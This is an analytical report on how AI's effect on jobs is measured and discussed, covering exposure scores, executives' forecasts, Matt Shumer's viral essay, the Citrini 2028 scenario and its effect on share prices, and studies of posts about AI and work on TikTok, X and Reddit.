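Many later studies have nevertheless followed the task-based approach. The European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency, reviewed the research and concluded that early work focused on displacement and gave a gloomy picture, while more refined studies find that the most common effect is a change in the mix of tasks within jobs.

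### Tasks AI could speed up and tasks people give it

In a March 2026 study, Anthropic compared the beta scores with records of how people use Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but people used it for 33%.

Observed exposure counts a task only if it is feasible under beta and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks Claude does on its own get full weight, and tasks where it helps a person get half. Suppose a chatbot could speed up eight of a job's ten equally long tasks. The theoretical score is 80%. If people hand two of those eight tasks to Claude, use it as a helper on two more and never use it for the other four, observed exposure is (2 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 30%.

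In a chart caption, Anthropic describes the theoretical figure as the share of tasks that language models "could theoretically perform". But beta measures time saved, so a person may still have to spend half the usual time on each task. Anyone who takes the caption literally would conclude that AI can already do 94% of a programmer's job.

The 33% covers only Claude. Anthropic had not seen it authorise drug refills, for example, but a pharmacy might use another program for that. The records date from August and November 2025, so actual use was probably higher by late 2026. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none. For every additional ten percentage points of coverage, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of an occupation's growth between 2024 and 2034 was 0.6 points lower. The 75-point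 gap between programmers and cooks thus corresponds to a difference of about 4.5 points in projected growth over the decade. Beta alone had no such relationship with the projections.

### 5.5 million exposed workers, or 74 million

Researchers can change the number of exposed workers more than tenfold by changing how they weight tasks, without disagreeing about what AI can do. Beta gives half credit for tasks that need added software or the ability to interpret images, but this weight is only a convention. Mouchel and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried other weights and recounted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, first with the original scores and then with their own.

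| Credit for tasks that need more than a chatbot | Original scores (millions of workers) | Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated scores (millions of workers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Three quarters | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 45.0 |

On the original scores, the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to 57%. The cut-off widens this range because it counts either all of an occupation's workers or none of them. For example, an occupation with 20% of its tasks directly exposed and 50% needing more software scores 0.45 if the software-dependent tasks get the usual weight of 0.5, which leaves all its workers out. A weight of 0.75 raises the score to 0.575 and includes them all. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much credit to give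 today for software that nobody has built yet.

Mouchel and colleagues produced their own scores by having seven freely downloadable AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks under an updated 2026 definition. They gave the models recent news and research on each task and details of the workplace, then adjusted the scores towards observed Claude use. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. Without the added context, 49.9 million workers would have counted as exposed instead of 30.1 million. The new scores are not a neutral correction of the old ones, because people had used Claude for less than a tenth of the tasks, so the adjustment favoured whichever model gave the lowest ratings.

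The choice of exposure score can also change a study's conclusion. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) found that occupations more exposed to AI tended to have better working conditions. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, training and pay, the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero with the score by Eloundou and colleagues, but it remained with a score that links AI to the abilities a job requires.

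### What AI executives forecast

Executives' forecasts usually come without an exposure score or a published method. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He based this on how fast the models were improving and his expectation that employers would act quickly once they saw the savings. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues there that AI differs from earlier machines because it advances faster than people can retrain and covers most kinds of mental work at once, so a displaced analyst could not simply move to a similar office job.

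Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. His deadline is much shorter than Amodei's, but it applies to tasks, not jobs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and jobs.

Anthropic's own economists calculated that if employers laid off every worker in the most exposed tenth, US unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, which is still in the lower part of Amodei's range. The actual rate in November 2026 was 4.0%. The economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but found tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers. The five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030, so it could still come true, but nearly all of the rise would have to happen in the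 remaining three and a half years.

Critics think AI companies' warnings about job losses help to sell their products. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, points to the trillions of dollars going into AI infrastructure and quotes a Wall Street Journal report that backers expect the savings from replacing white-collar workers to repay the investment. On this account, forecasts that frighten workers can also encourage investors. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, calls the warnings "an odd marketing pitch" but thinks the companies believed them. Amodei says he gives such warnings because the people building the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming.

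These explanations are compatible, since executives can believe a forecast and also use it to raise money. A sincere forecast can still be wrong. People who build AI models know better than outsiders what the next one will do, but they have no special knowledge of how fast an insurance company will reorganise its claims department or how many new tasks will appear. Smith makes a related criticism of the technology workers he knows in San Francisco, most of whom, he writes, believe in mass displacement as an article of faith. As a counterexample, he cites software engineers who now write less code themselves but spend more time deciding what AI should write and checking the result.

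### The 28 studies behind the headlines

TechEquity, an advocacy group that campaigns on technology and workers' rights, reviewed the 28 studies of AI and jobs that it found most widely cited in news and opinion articles. The title of the full report, *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026), takes up a phrase from Axios's headline on the Amodei interview. A summary for the public, TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, sorts the studies by conclusion:

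- 13 find that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement.
- 13 find it unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs.
- 2 find that new jobs and opportunities will offset any displacement.

The studies draw on government figures for employment and wages, company records of hiring and firing, and usage data from AI companies. TechEquity mainly objects that some of the most cited studies use only the AI companies' data. More than half of the 13 studies that find displacement also relied on an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, in some cases the same model being assessed. TechEquity adds that exposure studies treat a job as a list of separate tasks and assume that an employer will replace a worker whose tasks AI can do. The criticism about replacement applies more to how people use the scores than to the scores themselves.

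TechEquity concludes that the most rigorous studies are the least certain and don't make headlines. This is hard to reconcile with its own sample, because it chose all 28 studies for being widely cited in the press, including the 13 that reach no firm conclusion. Another 13 fall into the displacement group, but this even split describes what journalists cite, and a sample of all the research might look quite different. The displacement group combines studies that measure displacement now with studies that predict it, so it is difficult to say how many of those 13 found that anybody had already lost a job.

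The group's view is that displacement is a choice. It presents the story of unstoppable AI as convenient for employers, ends on images of workers organising, and argues that action need not wait for researchers to agree. This doesn't invalidate its count, but "rigorous" is its own judgement, and the studies it calls rigorous support its view. It also misdescribes beta, the measure it criticises. Its summary defines an exposed task as one that AI could do at least as well as an expert, but beta measures only time saved.

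## How a warning spreads on social platforms

Few Americans read a detailed article about AI in any given month, so the forecasts and exposure scores behind the fear probably reach most people as a headline or a short post. In the Pew Research Center study *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) analysed the pages that 900 US adults opened in a web browser in March 2025. About half (52%) opened a news page that mentioned AI, but the mention was usually incidental, such as a headline in the sidebar. Only 8% opened a news article that discussed AI in depth, and even those articles weren't necessarily about work. Pew's examples concern Nvidia's chips, a copyright petition by Hollywood stars, and a man whom a chatbot had falsely accused of a serious crime.

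The study can't show that social media filled the gap. Pew's data left out mobile apps and the personalised feeds of X and TikTok, where someone might see a dozen posts about layoffs in an evening. Three quarters of participants visited a social media page that mentioned AI, but in many cases the mention was only Facebook's link to its own AI tool.

### From a first audience to a ranked feed

A warning that reaches millions of people typically spreads in five steps:

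1. The platform shows the post to a first audience.
2. Ranking software predicts how other people will react and shows the post more widely if it expects a strong reaction.
3. Users share the post with their own followers.
4. News outlets report on the post itself, often because so many people have seen it.
5. People post about the coverage, and those posts go through the same steps.

Nobody checks a post for accuracy before it appears, but its first audience depends heavily on who posts it. A chief executive with five million followers starts with a far larger one than a dismissed claims processor with two hundred, and most warnings reach only a few acquaintances. People who follow an AI entrepreneur also tend to be interested in AI already, which makes them more likely to react.

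Most large platforms then use engagement ranking, which orders a feed by the likes, replies, shares or viewing time that the software predicts for each post. Suppose a platform counts one reply as ten likes. If the software predicts that 3% of viewers will like a calm post about AI and 0.1% will reply, the post scores 3 + 10 × 0.1 = 4 points per hundred viewers. If it predicts that 2% will like an alarming post and 0.5% will reply, that post scores 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7 points. The alarming post ranks higher although fewer people are expected to like it, and angry replies count as much as grateful ones. Real formulas use many more signals and different weights. Ranking can also stop an alarming post from spreading, because the software shows it less if people start to scroll past.

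The largest experiment on alarming language tested news headlines rather than posts in social media feeds. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed records from Upworthy, a news site that showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. The data covered 22,743 trials, with about 105,000 versions and 5.7 million clicks. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

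That 2.3% is a relative increase, so the effect on any one headline is small. If 1.5% of people would have clicked on a headline, one more negative word would raise the share to about 1.53%, or roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 people. An editor who tests thousands of headlines would still learn to prefer the gloomier ones. However, words associated with sadness drew more clicks, while those associated with fear drew slightly fewer, so the study is weaker evidence that frightening headlines win clicks than people often assume.

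Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared posts from the ranked Twitter feeds of 806 users in February 2023 with the posts the same users would have seen in time order, and asked the users about both sets. Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feeds expressed anger, against 52% in time order, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, against 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts selected by the ranking.

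A randomised experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X (formerly Twitter), gave a similar result around the 2024 presidential election. According to the summary in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026), engagement ranking promoted contentious political posts, increased moral outrage and made users worse at judging what other people consider normal. Chronological feeds contained much less toxic material, and users enjoyed the platform just as much.

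It is reasonable to infer that engagement ranking also favours warnings about AI and jobs, but none of these experiments was about jobs. Upworthy's stories covered many subjects, and the two feed studies mainly show that ranking favours political anger. Worry about redundancy is a different emotion and has no obvious opposing side, although an executive who boasts of replacing staff might become one.

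Bose's own data are closer to the subject, and at first they seem to show that warnings draw less engagement than optimistic posts. Bose compared 61 posts on X by technology leaders, who mostly stress the opportunities of AI, with 35 posts by people who stress job losses. The leaders' posts drew about three times as much engagement on average, and a gap remained after Bose adjusted for their larger followings.

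But the comparison appears to rest on only three accounts, although Bose picked ten for each side. The average following for the 35 job-loss posts is exactly 725,000. The largest account on that list, the technology journalist Trung Phan's, has the same following, so all 35 posts must be Phan's. The leaders' average following is what 49 posts by Google's Sundar Pichai and 12 by OpenAI's Sam Altman would give. It is nine times Phan's, so Phan got about three times as much engagement per follower. Bose's adjustment misses this because it divides by the logarithm of the following, which shrinks a ninefold difference to less than 1.2. When Bose searched for phrases such as "AI took my job" instead of choosing accounts, the two sides drew about equal engagement, and the leaders' advantage did not appear on Reddit either. The study shows that famous people get attention, but it provides little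 evidence on whether optimism or alarm spreads further.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a small company that makes an AI writing tool. In February 2026 he posted an essay on X that compared the moment to February 2020, when few people outside Asia were worried about a new virus. In the shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job, because he could describe an app, leave for four hours and return to a finished product. He expected the same to happen in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other fields within one to five years. He repeated Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs and added that many people in the industry thought it was conservative.

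Much of the essay is practical advice. Shumer told readers to pay for the best chatbot, practise with it for an hour a day, save money, and rethink what they tell their children about college and careers. He ended by asking them to share the essay with someone they cared about. Readers could feel helpful instead of alarmist when they passed it on, which may have helped it spread as much as any ranking algorithm did.

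The essay had 40 million views and 18,000 reposts by the morning of Wednesday 11 February, according to Ground News' *An AI founder’s viral 5,000-word post*. A week later, Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, put views at more than 80 million. On 28 February, *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported 85 million. Nearly half of the views therefore came within the first days, and few came after the first week and a half.

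Views are a poor measure of readers because X counts one whenever a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 53,000 likes when the essay had 33 million views, or about one like for every 620 views. Nobody outside X knows how many people finished the 4,783-word essay. Many probably saw only the title, the opening lines about the pandemic and a friend's comment above them.

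The replies were split, but not along party lines. At the conservative Daily Wire, Tim Rice mocked a man who sells AI tools for telling people that the only way out was to buy AI tools, while Matt Walsh called the essay "really good" and predicted that AI would wipe out millions of jobs. Jeffrey Bilbro, an editor at Front Porch Republic, dismissed it as "AI-generated word salad". Megan McArdle of the Washington Post answered that if machine-written text could persuade so many people, we should expect more disruption. Critics who replied to or quoted the essay also added to its engagement, so under a formula like the one above they would have helped spread it.

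Critics make Rice's complaint about commercial motives against AI executives too, though the subscriptions Shumer recommended were to Claude and ChatGPT. Olson made a better objection, that the essay has no figures to show that AI will soon put millions of professionals out of work, only anecdotes, most of them about software. She also pointed to a trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. But that trial dated from 2025, and Shumer was describing newer models, so it is weak evidence against him on programming. The software engineers Noah Smith describes now mostly supervise AI, which fits Shumer's account at least partly, but they still have jobs. The essay gives no reason to think that lawyers or accountants will lose theirs on the timetable it suggests.

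By 11 February the essay had moved from X to the press. Fortune printed a shortened version that day under Shumer's name, and Mediaite wrote about the argument over it. At this step the number of views is itself news, and a reporter can write that a warning has drawn 33 million views without finding out whether it is right. Editors also commission replies, which provide a check but take time. Fortune ran one nine days after the essay, when the essay already had most of the views it would ever get. In that reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed but called the rest of Shumer's essay irresponsible.

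Attention to a single event also fades. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) treats AI news like an infection that passes between users who follow each other. Its test case is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released on 20 January 2025. Posts about it spiked almost simultaneously among AI enthusiasts and academics, then faded before 1 March. Such a burst can keep a subject in view for weeks, but a lasting change in opinion needs repeated bursts or another cause, such as people's own experience of AI at work.

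### A memo from 2028

The next burst came within two weeks. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small firm that sells investment analysis on the newsletter platform Substack, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario of about 7,000 words. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah, who runs an AI-focused investment fund, according to Newswav's *Doomsday AI report goes viral*. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

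The memo describes a loop. AI improves, so companies need fewer office workers and lay some off. The dismissed workers spend less, which reduces companies' profits, and the companies respond by spending more on AI and less on staff. Eventually well-paid borrowers with excellent credit can no longer afford their mortgages. The memo calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", but it contains many invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. Anyone who saw only a screenshot of one of those headlines would not have seen that disclaimer.

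Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, shared the Citrini report with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." The newsletter writer Linas writes in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the report got 16 million views on X and that more than a dozen outlets had covered it by the end of Monday. By Tuesday, less than two days after the fictional recession scenario was published, Shah was on Bloomberg television calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI (Bloomberg, *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI*, 2026).

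Economists objected to the loop. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that shortages of energy and computing power would slow AI's expansion, and that cheaper production normally raises real incomes and creates demand for other work. It also noted that demand for software engineers was up 11% from a year earlier. In a thread on the forum LessWrong about the scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one commenter quoted the argument that if machines produce more and consumers buy less, governments can cut interest rates or hand out money until spending recovers. Another replied that a government that can do this may not do it in time. This is the main point in dispute, because the scenario requires both rapid job losses and a slow government response.

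Articles reporting the rebuttals had to retell the scenario first. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented Citadel's case on 26 February. The same day, Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, announced he would cut its workforce by 40% and said AI tools had changed how to run a company. Shumer then posted on X that Block was one of the first big examples of AI driving layoffs and told doubters to think again.

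### The link to falling share prices

Journalists linked both essays to falls in share prices that month. But software companies had already lost $1 trillion in value in one week before Shumer published his, and he mentions the loss in it. Olson traces that fall to Anthropic's release of 11 add-ons for its AI agent Cowork, one of which performed legal tasks. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, did drop 1.6% on 12 February, while Shumer's essay was spreading. However, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) describes investors who were once again selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. Some of them had no doubt seen the essay, but it seems more likely that the slump made people take Shumer seriously than that he caused it.

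The evidence that Citrini's scenario moved the market is stronger. On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after its publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1.7%, or 822 points. DePorre's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (2026) called the report the primary reason for the falls. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious, using the words "may have been" and "partly".

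The best evidence that the memo affected share prices is which shares fell. The memo predicts that AI agents will shop around for their owners and cut out middlemen that charge fees. A LessWrong commenter noted that several companies named in the memo dropped far more than the market that day: American Express by 7.2%, the delivery company DoorDash by 6.6% and Mastercard by 5.8%. The Edge Singapore also linked the falls in delivery and payment shares to the memo. It is hard to think of other news that weekend that would have hurt a food-delivery company and two card companies so much more than the rest of the market.

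The link to the market as a whole is much weaker, because two other things happened at the same time. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) mentions President Trump's decision to raise his newest tariffs before it mentions AI. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM is in the Dow, so that announcement caused part of the 822-point fall. Cybersecurity shares had also fallen the Friday before, two days ahead of the memo, when Anthropic launched a security feature. CrowdStrike lost 8% that day, according to Axios (2026).

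The S&P 500's fall was not unusually large. It was the index's worst day in nearly two weeks, according to a sceptical Financial Times item reposted in Slashdot's *Which Piece of Speculative Fiction Had the Greatest Single-Day Stock Market Impact?*. The drop on 12 February was bigger, and no new work of fiction could explain it. Most of the affected shares seemed to have recovered within days, according to Folta's *This week the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story*.

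A proper test of the memo's effect would compare the companies it names with similar ones it leaves out, hour by hour, on a day with no other news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies share prices around these dates but combines 23 and 24 February, so it can't separate the memo's effect from that of Anthropic's announcements. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the selling to a bank run set off by an unfounded rumour, with nervous investors selling because they expected others to sell. On that reading, the memo mattered mainly because it gave already nervous investors a list of companies to sell.

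Even a clear effect on share prices would be weak evidence about jobs. Investors who sold DoorDash were worried about its fees, and a company can lose its profits without AI replacing any of its staff. A company can also gain from replacing staff, and Block's shares rose by nearly 14% the day after Dorsey announced the layoffs.

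## What posts about AI and jobs say, and how far they reach

Matt Shumer's essay and the Citrini memo were unusual. On TikTok and YouTube, most of the popular videos about AI are not warnings, and most of the warnings are not about work. The largest recent count is *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 videos posted on the two platforms in 2026. Its figures imply that roughly 3% of views went to videos about AI taking jobs and about 19% to videos about using AI to find work or get more done.

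### How the videos divide

The researchers searched both platforms for keywords linked to positive or negative views of AI and used software to transcribe the videos they found. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then used the transcripts to filter the videos by relevance and stance, recheck them more strictly, and give each one a topic. The researchers set the thresholds by checking samples by hand. They weighted each topic by reach, so one video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each. The videos had more than 2 billion views in total, an average of about 80,000 each.

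The researchers call the two sides "adopters" and "resisters", because someone who posts an AI-made video of a dancing panda is using the technology without arguing for it. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about 3 to 1. If views split the same way, the resisting side got 25% of them. Job loss made up 13% of that side, so it would account for about 3% of all views (0.25 × 0.13).

| Topic | Side | Share of that side | Rough share of all views |
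|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | Adopting | 43% | 32% |
| Career and productivity help | Adopting | 25% | 19% |
| Creative tools | Adopting | 15% | 11% |
| Education and learning | Adopting | 8% | 6% |
| Theft of artists' work | Resisting | 22% | 6% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Resisting | 19% | 5% |
| Job loss | Resisting | 13% | 3% |
| General dislike of AI | Resisting | 13% | 3% |
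| Threats to human survival | Resisting | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | Resisting | 6% | 2% |

The last column assumes that the 3-to-1 ratio applies to views as well as to numbers of videos, which is unclear from the analysis. The result doesn't depend heavily on this assumption. Even if resisting videos had drawn half of all views, job loss would account for only 6.5%. The calculation also leaves out neutral videos, such as a news report that takes no side, and any video that the keywords missed. The keywords could miss, for example, a woman telling her followers that her employer "got a bot to do it".

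The memes distort the comparison more. A panda video doesn't show what its maker thinks of AI at work, and one reader of the analysis objected that counting it as positive confuses the form of a video with its content. Without the memes, the adopters' lead shrinks from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The share for job loss rises to about 5%, and the share for career help is 28%, still nearly six times as much.

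Three percent of 2 billion views is about 65 million, while Shumer's essay alone had 85 million on X. Platforms count views differently and the sample doesn't include every video, but the comparison suggests that a single viral post can reach as many people as thousands of ordinary ones.

Studies also disagree about how much people discuss work partly because they use different categories. Of the 595,403 Chinese posts in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), 152,485 dealt with AI's effects on society, and the most common topic among these was "work, productivity, and industrial application", at 37%. That topic would include a factory manager's praise for new software as well as a clerk's fear for her job, so the 37% doesn't measure worry. The study doesn't list the work topic among the mostly negative ones, such as deepfakes (83% negative) and privacy (64%).

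### Horses, Zuckerberg and "our generation"

The job-loss videos in the *Memes > Doom* sample are more personal than the forecasts of AI executives. The gaming creator camman18 posted one on TikTok called "IM BEING REPLACED BY AI", and many others describe AI taking a particular person's work. Their creators often blame a named person, such as Mark Zuckerberg, or a group, such as "Silicon Valley tech bros". Younger creators tend to speak for their age group, with lines like "our generation is cooked", meaning finished.

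Some videos make a general argument, such as one on YouTube titled "What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us", which compares workers to horses. Engines made most horses unnecessary instead of making them more productive. The analogy works only if people, like horses, have nothing else to offer an employer once a machine can do their present task. Economists who doubt mass displacement reject that assumption.

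The videos are often about manual and service jobs, particularly on TikTok, while Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman have warned mainly about office work. The videos also differ from the usage data, in which cooks and bartenders had no observed exposure. The people who make and watch them may do those jobs themselves, or they may have robots in mind. Viewers could end up worried about work that current chatbots barely affect.

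Career videos may reflect some of the same fear. The most popular kinds include job-hunting help, with titles such as "job search just became unfair". People who are relaxed about the job market have little reason to watch these videos. The analysis counts them as embracing AI, but their viewers may be using AI because they think they'll lose out otherwise.

### Views are not agreement

A view is counted when a video starts playing, whether or not the viewer likes it. Another reader of *Memes > Doom* pointed out that a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" gets the same label as one that people love. By this argument, the 3-to-1 ratio measures what creators have an incentive to produce and what platforms choose to show, rather than public opinion.

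There is some evidence that platforms show people a lot of AI material they did not ask for. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the video-editing company Kapwing examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. New accounts have no viewing history, so TikTok could not have chosen these videos based on what the user had watched before. Kapwing sells tools to people who make videos, and "junk" is a matter of judgement, but even half that rate would add a great many views to the memes category.

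*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compared the wording of videos about AI with their audience figures. Videos about entertainment and practical uses tended to get more views, likes and comments together. Videos on controversies, such as AI art and unregulated technology, attracted many comments, while speculation about the distant future appealed mostly to people who already knew the subject. Judging public feeling from comment sections would therefore make people seem angrier about AI than judging it from view counts.

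### Executives and critics on X

Bose's comparison of technology leaders with critics who stress job losses doesn't show which group reaches further on X. Its 96 posts appear to come from only three accounts, those of Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman for the leaders and Trung Phan for the critics. The result also depends on how one adjusts for the leaders' larger following. The leaders drew 3.12 times as much engagement per post before any adjustment and 2.69 times as much after Bose divided by the logarithm of followers. Dividing by the number of followers instead would give a ratio of 0.34, putting the critics ahead. Bose chose the logarithm because large accounts get less engagement per follower. That is a fair reason not to divide by the full number, but the data can't show where the right ratio lies between 0.34 and 2.69.

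Having so few accounts distorts a regression in the same study. Once it includes followers, the leaders' advantage is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056), and its estimated size is implausible, at about 1,770 times the critics' engagement. If every critical post is Phan's, the effect of followers can be estimated only by comparing Altman with Pichai. Altman has fewer followers, and the regression estimated that a larger following reduces engagement. It therefore predicted very high engagement for Phan, who has the smallest following, and the gap between that prediction and Phan's actual engagement was counted as a huge advantage for the leaders.

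The leaders' posts drew 485 replies on average, about one for every nine likes, while the critics' posts drew 21, about one for every 63 likes. A high ratio of replies to likes often means that people are arguing with a post, so part of the leaders' high engagement may be disagreement. Platforms that rank posts by engagement can still show them to more people as a result.

Most posts by ordinary people get little engagement. Bose searched for phrases such as "AI took my job" and found 224 posts that had drawn at least one reaction. Their median engagement score was 3, the equivalent of three likes, though the average was 55. The score adds a post's likes, twice its reposts and one and a half times its quotes. Posts with optimistic phrases had a lower median of 1.75.

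### What workers write on Reddit

Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums, is a better place to look for workers' own accounts because many of its forums are for a single occupation. *Future-Proof AI Act*, which Rao, Zhou and colleagues submitted to the European Union's AI Office in September 2024, covers 20 forums for groups such as writers, musicians, lawyers, nurses, programmers and teachers. The Princeton University team collected more than 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from December 2022 to July 2024. They used the model GPT-4o to pick out anecdotes about AI and work, sort them by type and group them into themes.

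The project's website, *ECHO*, lists 3,137 anecdotes, of which 1,425 are about job loss, 1,144 about using AI to work better and 568 about changing career. Job loss is the subject of 63% of the stories from creative workers, 40% of those from professionals and 14% of those from educators. This pattern is plausible because a client can replace a freelance copywriter with a chatbot overnight, but a school can't replace a teacher that way.

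The 1,425 stories come to about one in every 44,000 posts and comments. A small share is to be expected, since these forums cover everything from guitar strings to night shifts. The number also depends on the filter. The submission mentions more than 6,000 anecdotes about labour-market risks, nearly twice the total on the website.

Some of the team's published examples are better evidence of job loss to AI than others. One freelance writer lost the client who provided most of their income. The client, a marketer, admitted that the AI's work was worse but said he couldn't "ignore the profit margin". A software engineer passed on a friend's story about a company that had cut its engineers from 100 to 15. An animator wrote that work in Ottawa had dried up but didn't mention AI, and a paralegal listed under job displacement wrote, "I'm not worried for my job". Rao and colleagues warn that the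 model may have classified opinions as experiences. If their published examples are typical, the count of 1,425 is too high for people who lost work to AI and wrote about it. It also leaves out everyone who lost work and never posted.

In *AI as a threat?* (2025), Ton, a researcher at Central European University, compared posts from 2009 to 2024 in 72 occupational forums, from actuaries to firefighters. Many people feared displacement, but they also increasingly used AI and were generally willing to adapt. Members of professions that rely on mathematics and problem-solving were less worried about losing their jobs, while those in teaching and sales talked more about how to use AI. Ton used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison groups, to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT's release, and found that the release affected perceptions.

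Students and teachers seem to care more about their own prospects than about the fate of work in general. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers every post and comment from 26 education forums between November 2022 and April 2026, over 22 million in total. About 253,000 of them dealt with generative AI. Software grouped these by vocabulary into 17 themes, the largest being teachers catching students who cheat. Personal career anxiety, such as which degree is safe from AI, made up 10.2% of the AI posts and comments. Talk about AI replacing whole professions made up 0.9% of them, or about one in every 9,700 of all posts and comments in the forums.

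Posts about personal career worries received 21 comments on average, while posts about the replacement of professions received eight, half the average for all AI posts. The low figure for replacement posts was unusual, because negative themes generally drew more comments (a correlation of −0.72 between sentiment and comments per post). Yüce and colleagues think that people respond to threats they may have to act on, but not to abstract ones. That may help explain the success of Shumer's essay, which told readers what to do about their savings and their children's education.

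Career anxiety made up about a third of the AI discussion in the forums for nurses and medical students, and 18% in the law students' forum. Not all posts were gloomy. In one popular post, a user doubted that a hospital department would buy AI when it wouldn't replace a computer nearly ten years old.

These shares are approximate. Two people who labelled a sample of 583 posts by theme agreed on only 43% of them, though they agreed more often on broad groups of themes. Career anxiety's share of the discussion peaked at 11.4% in the third quarter of 2023, while polls recorded growing pessimism about jobs well into 2026. Students may have worried more but still written mostly about cheating accusations, so a theme's share of the discussion may not track how people feel.

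### One thread, two opposite readings

Measuring the tone of posts is harder than measuring their subject. In *Algorithmic anxiety*, Shekhar and Saurombe (2026) analysed 1,454 comments from a single 2025 Reddit thread that asked people who had lost their jobs to AI what had happened. They used two common tools, VADER and a version of the language model BERT trained on tweets. VADER scores individual words against a dictionary and adjusts for things like negation, while the BERT model takes the whole comment into account.

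| Tool | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| BERT | 12% | 37% | 51% |

Sarcasm explains part of the gap between VADER's and BERT's ratings. One person wrote, "Great news, everyone gets to retrain for jobs that do not exist yet!" VADER rated the comment positive because of the word "great", while BERT rated it negative. Shekhar and Saurombe trust BERT more, and for a comment like that they are clearly right. But the comments they inspected by hand were ones that VADER rated positive and BERT rated negative, a selection better suited to finding VADER's mistakes than BERT's. They also concede that a joke about losing a job may be a sign of coping.

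Some of the published figures contradict each other. Shekhar and Saurombe report that 659 comments were rated positive by VADER and negative by BERT. Given the percentages in the table, the two tools could then have agreed on at most 28% of the comments, which is what random guessing would produce. But they also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and that would require agreement on about 46%.

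The thread can't show how common AI job losses are, because it invited only people who had suffered one, and nobody checked their stories. Even so, the largest topic was corporate power and workplace politics (21%), ahead of job loss and replacement (18%). "Betrayed" was a more distinctive word in the thread than "unemployed", and the anger was mostly at executives, shareholders and consultants, as in the TikTok videos.

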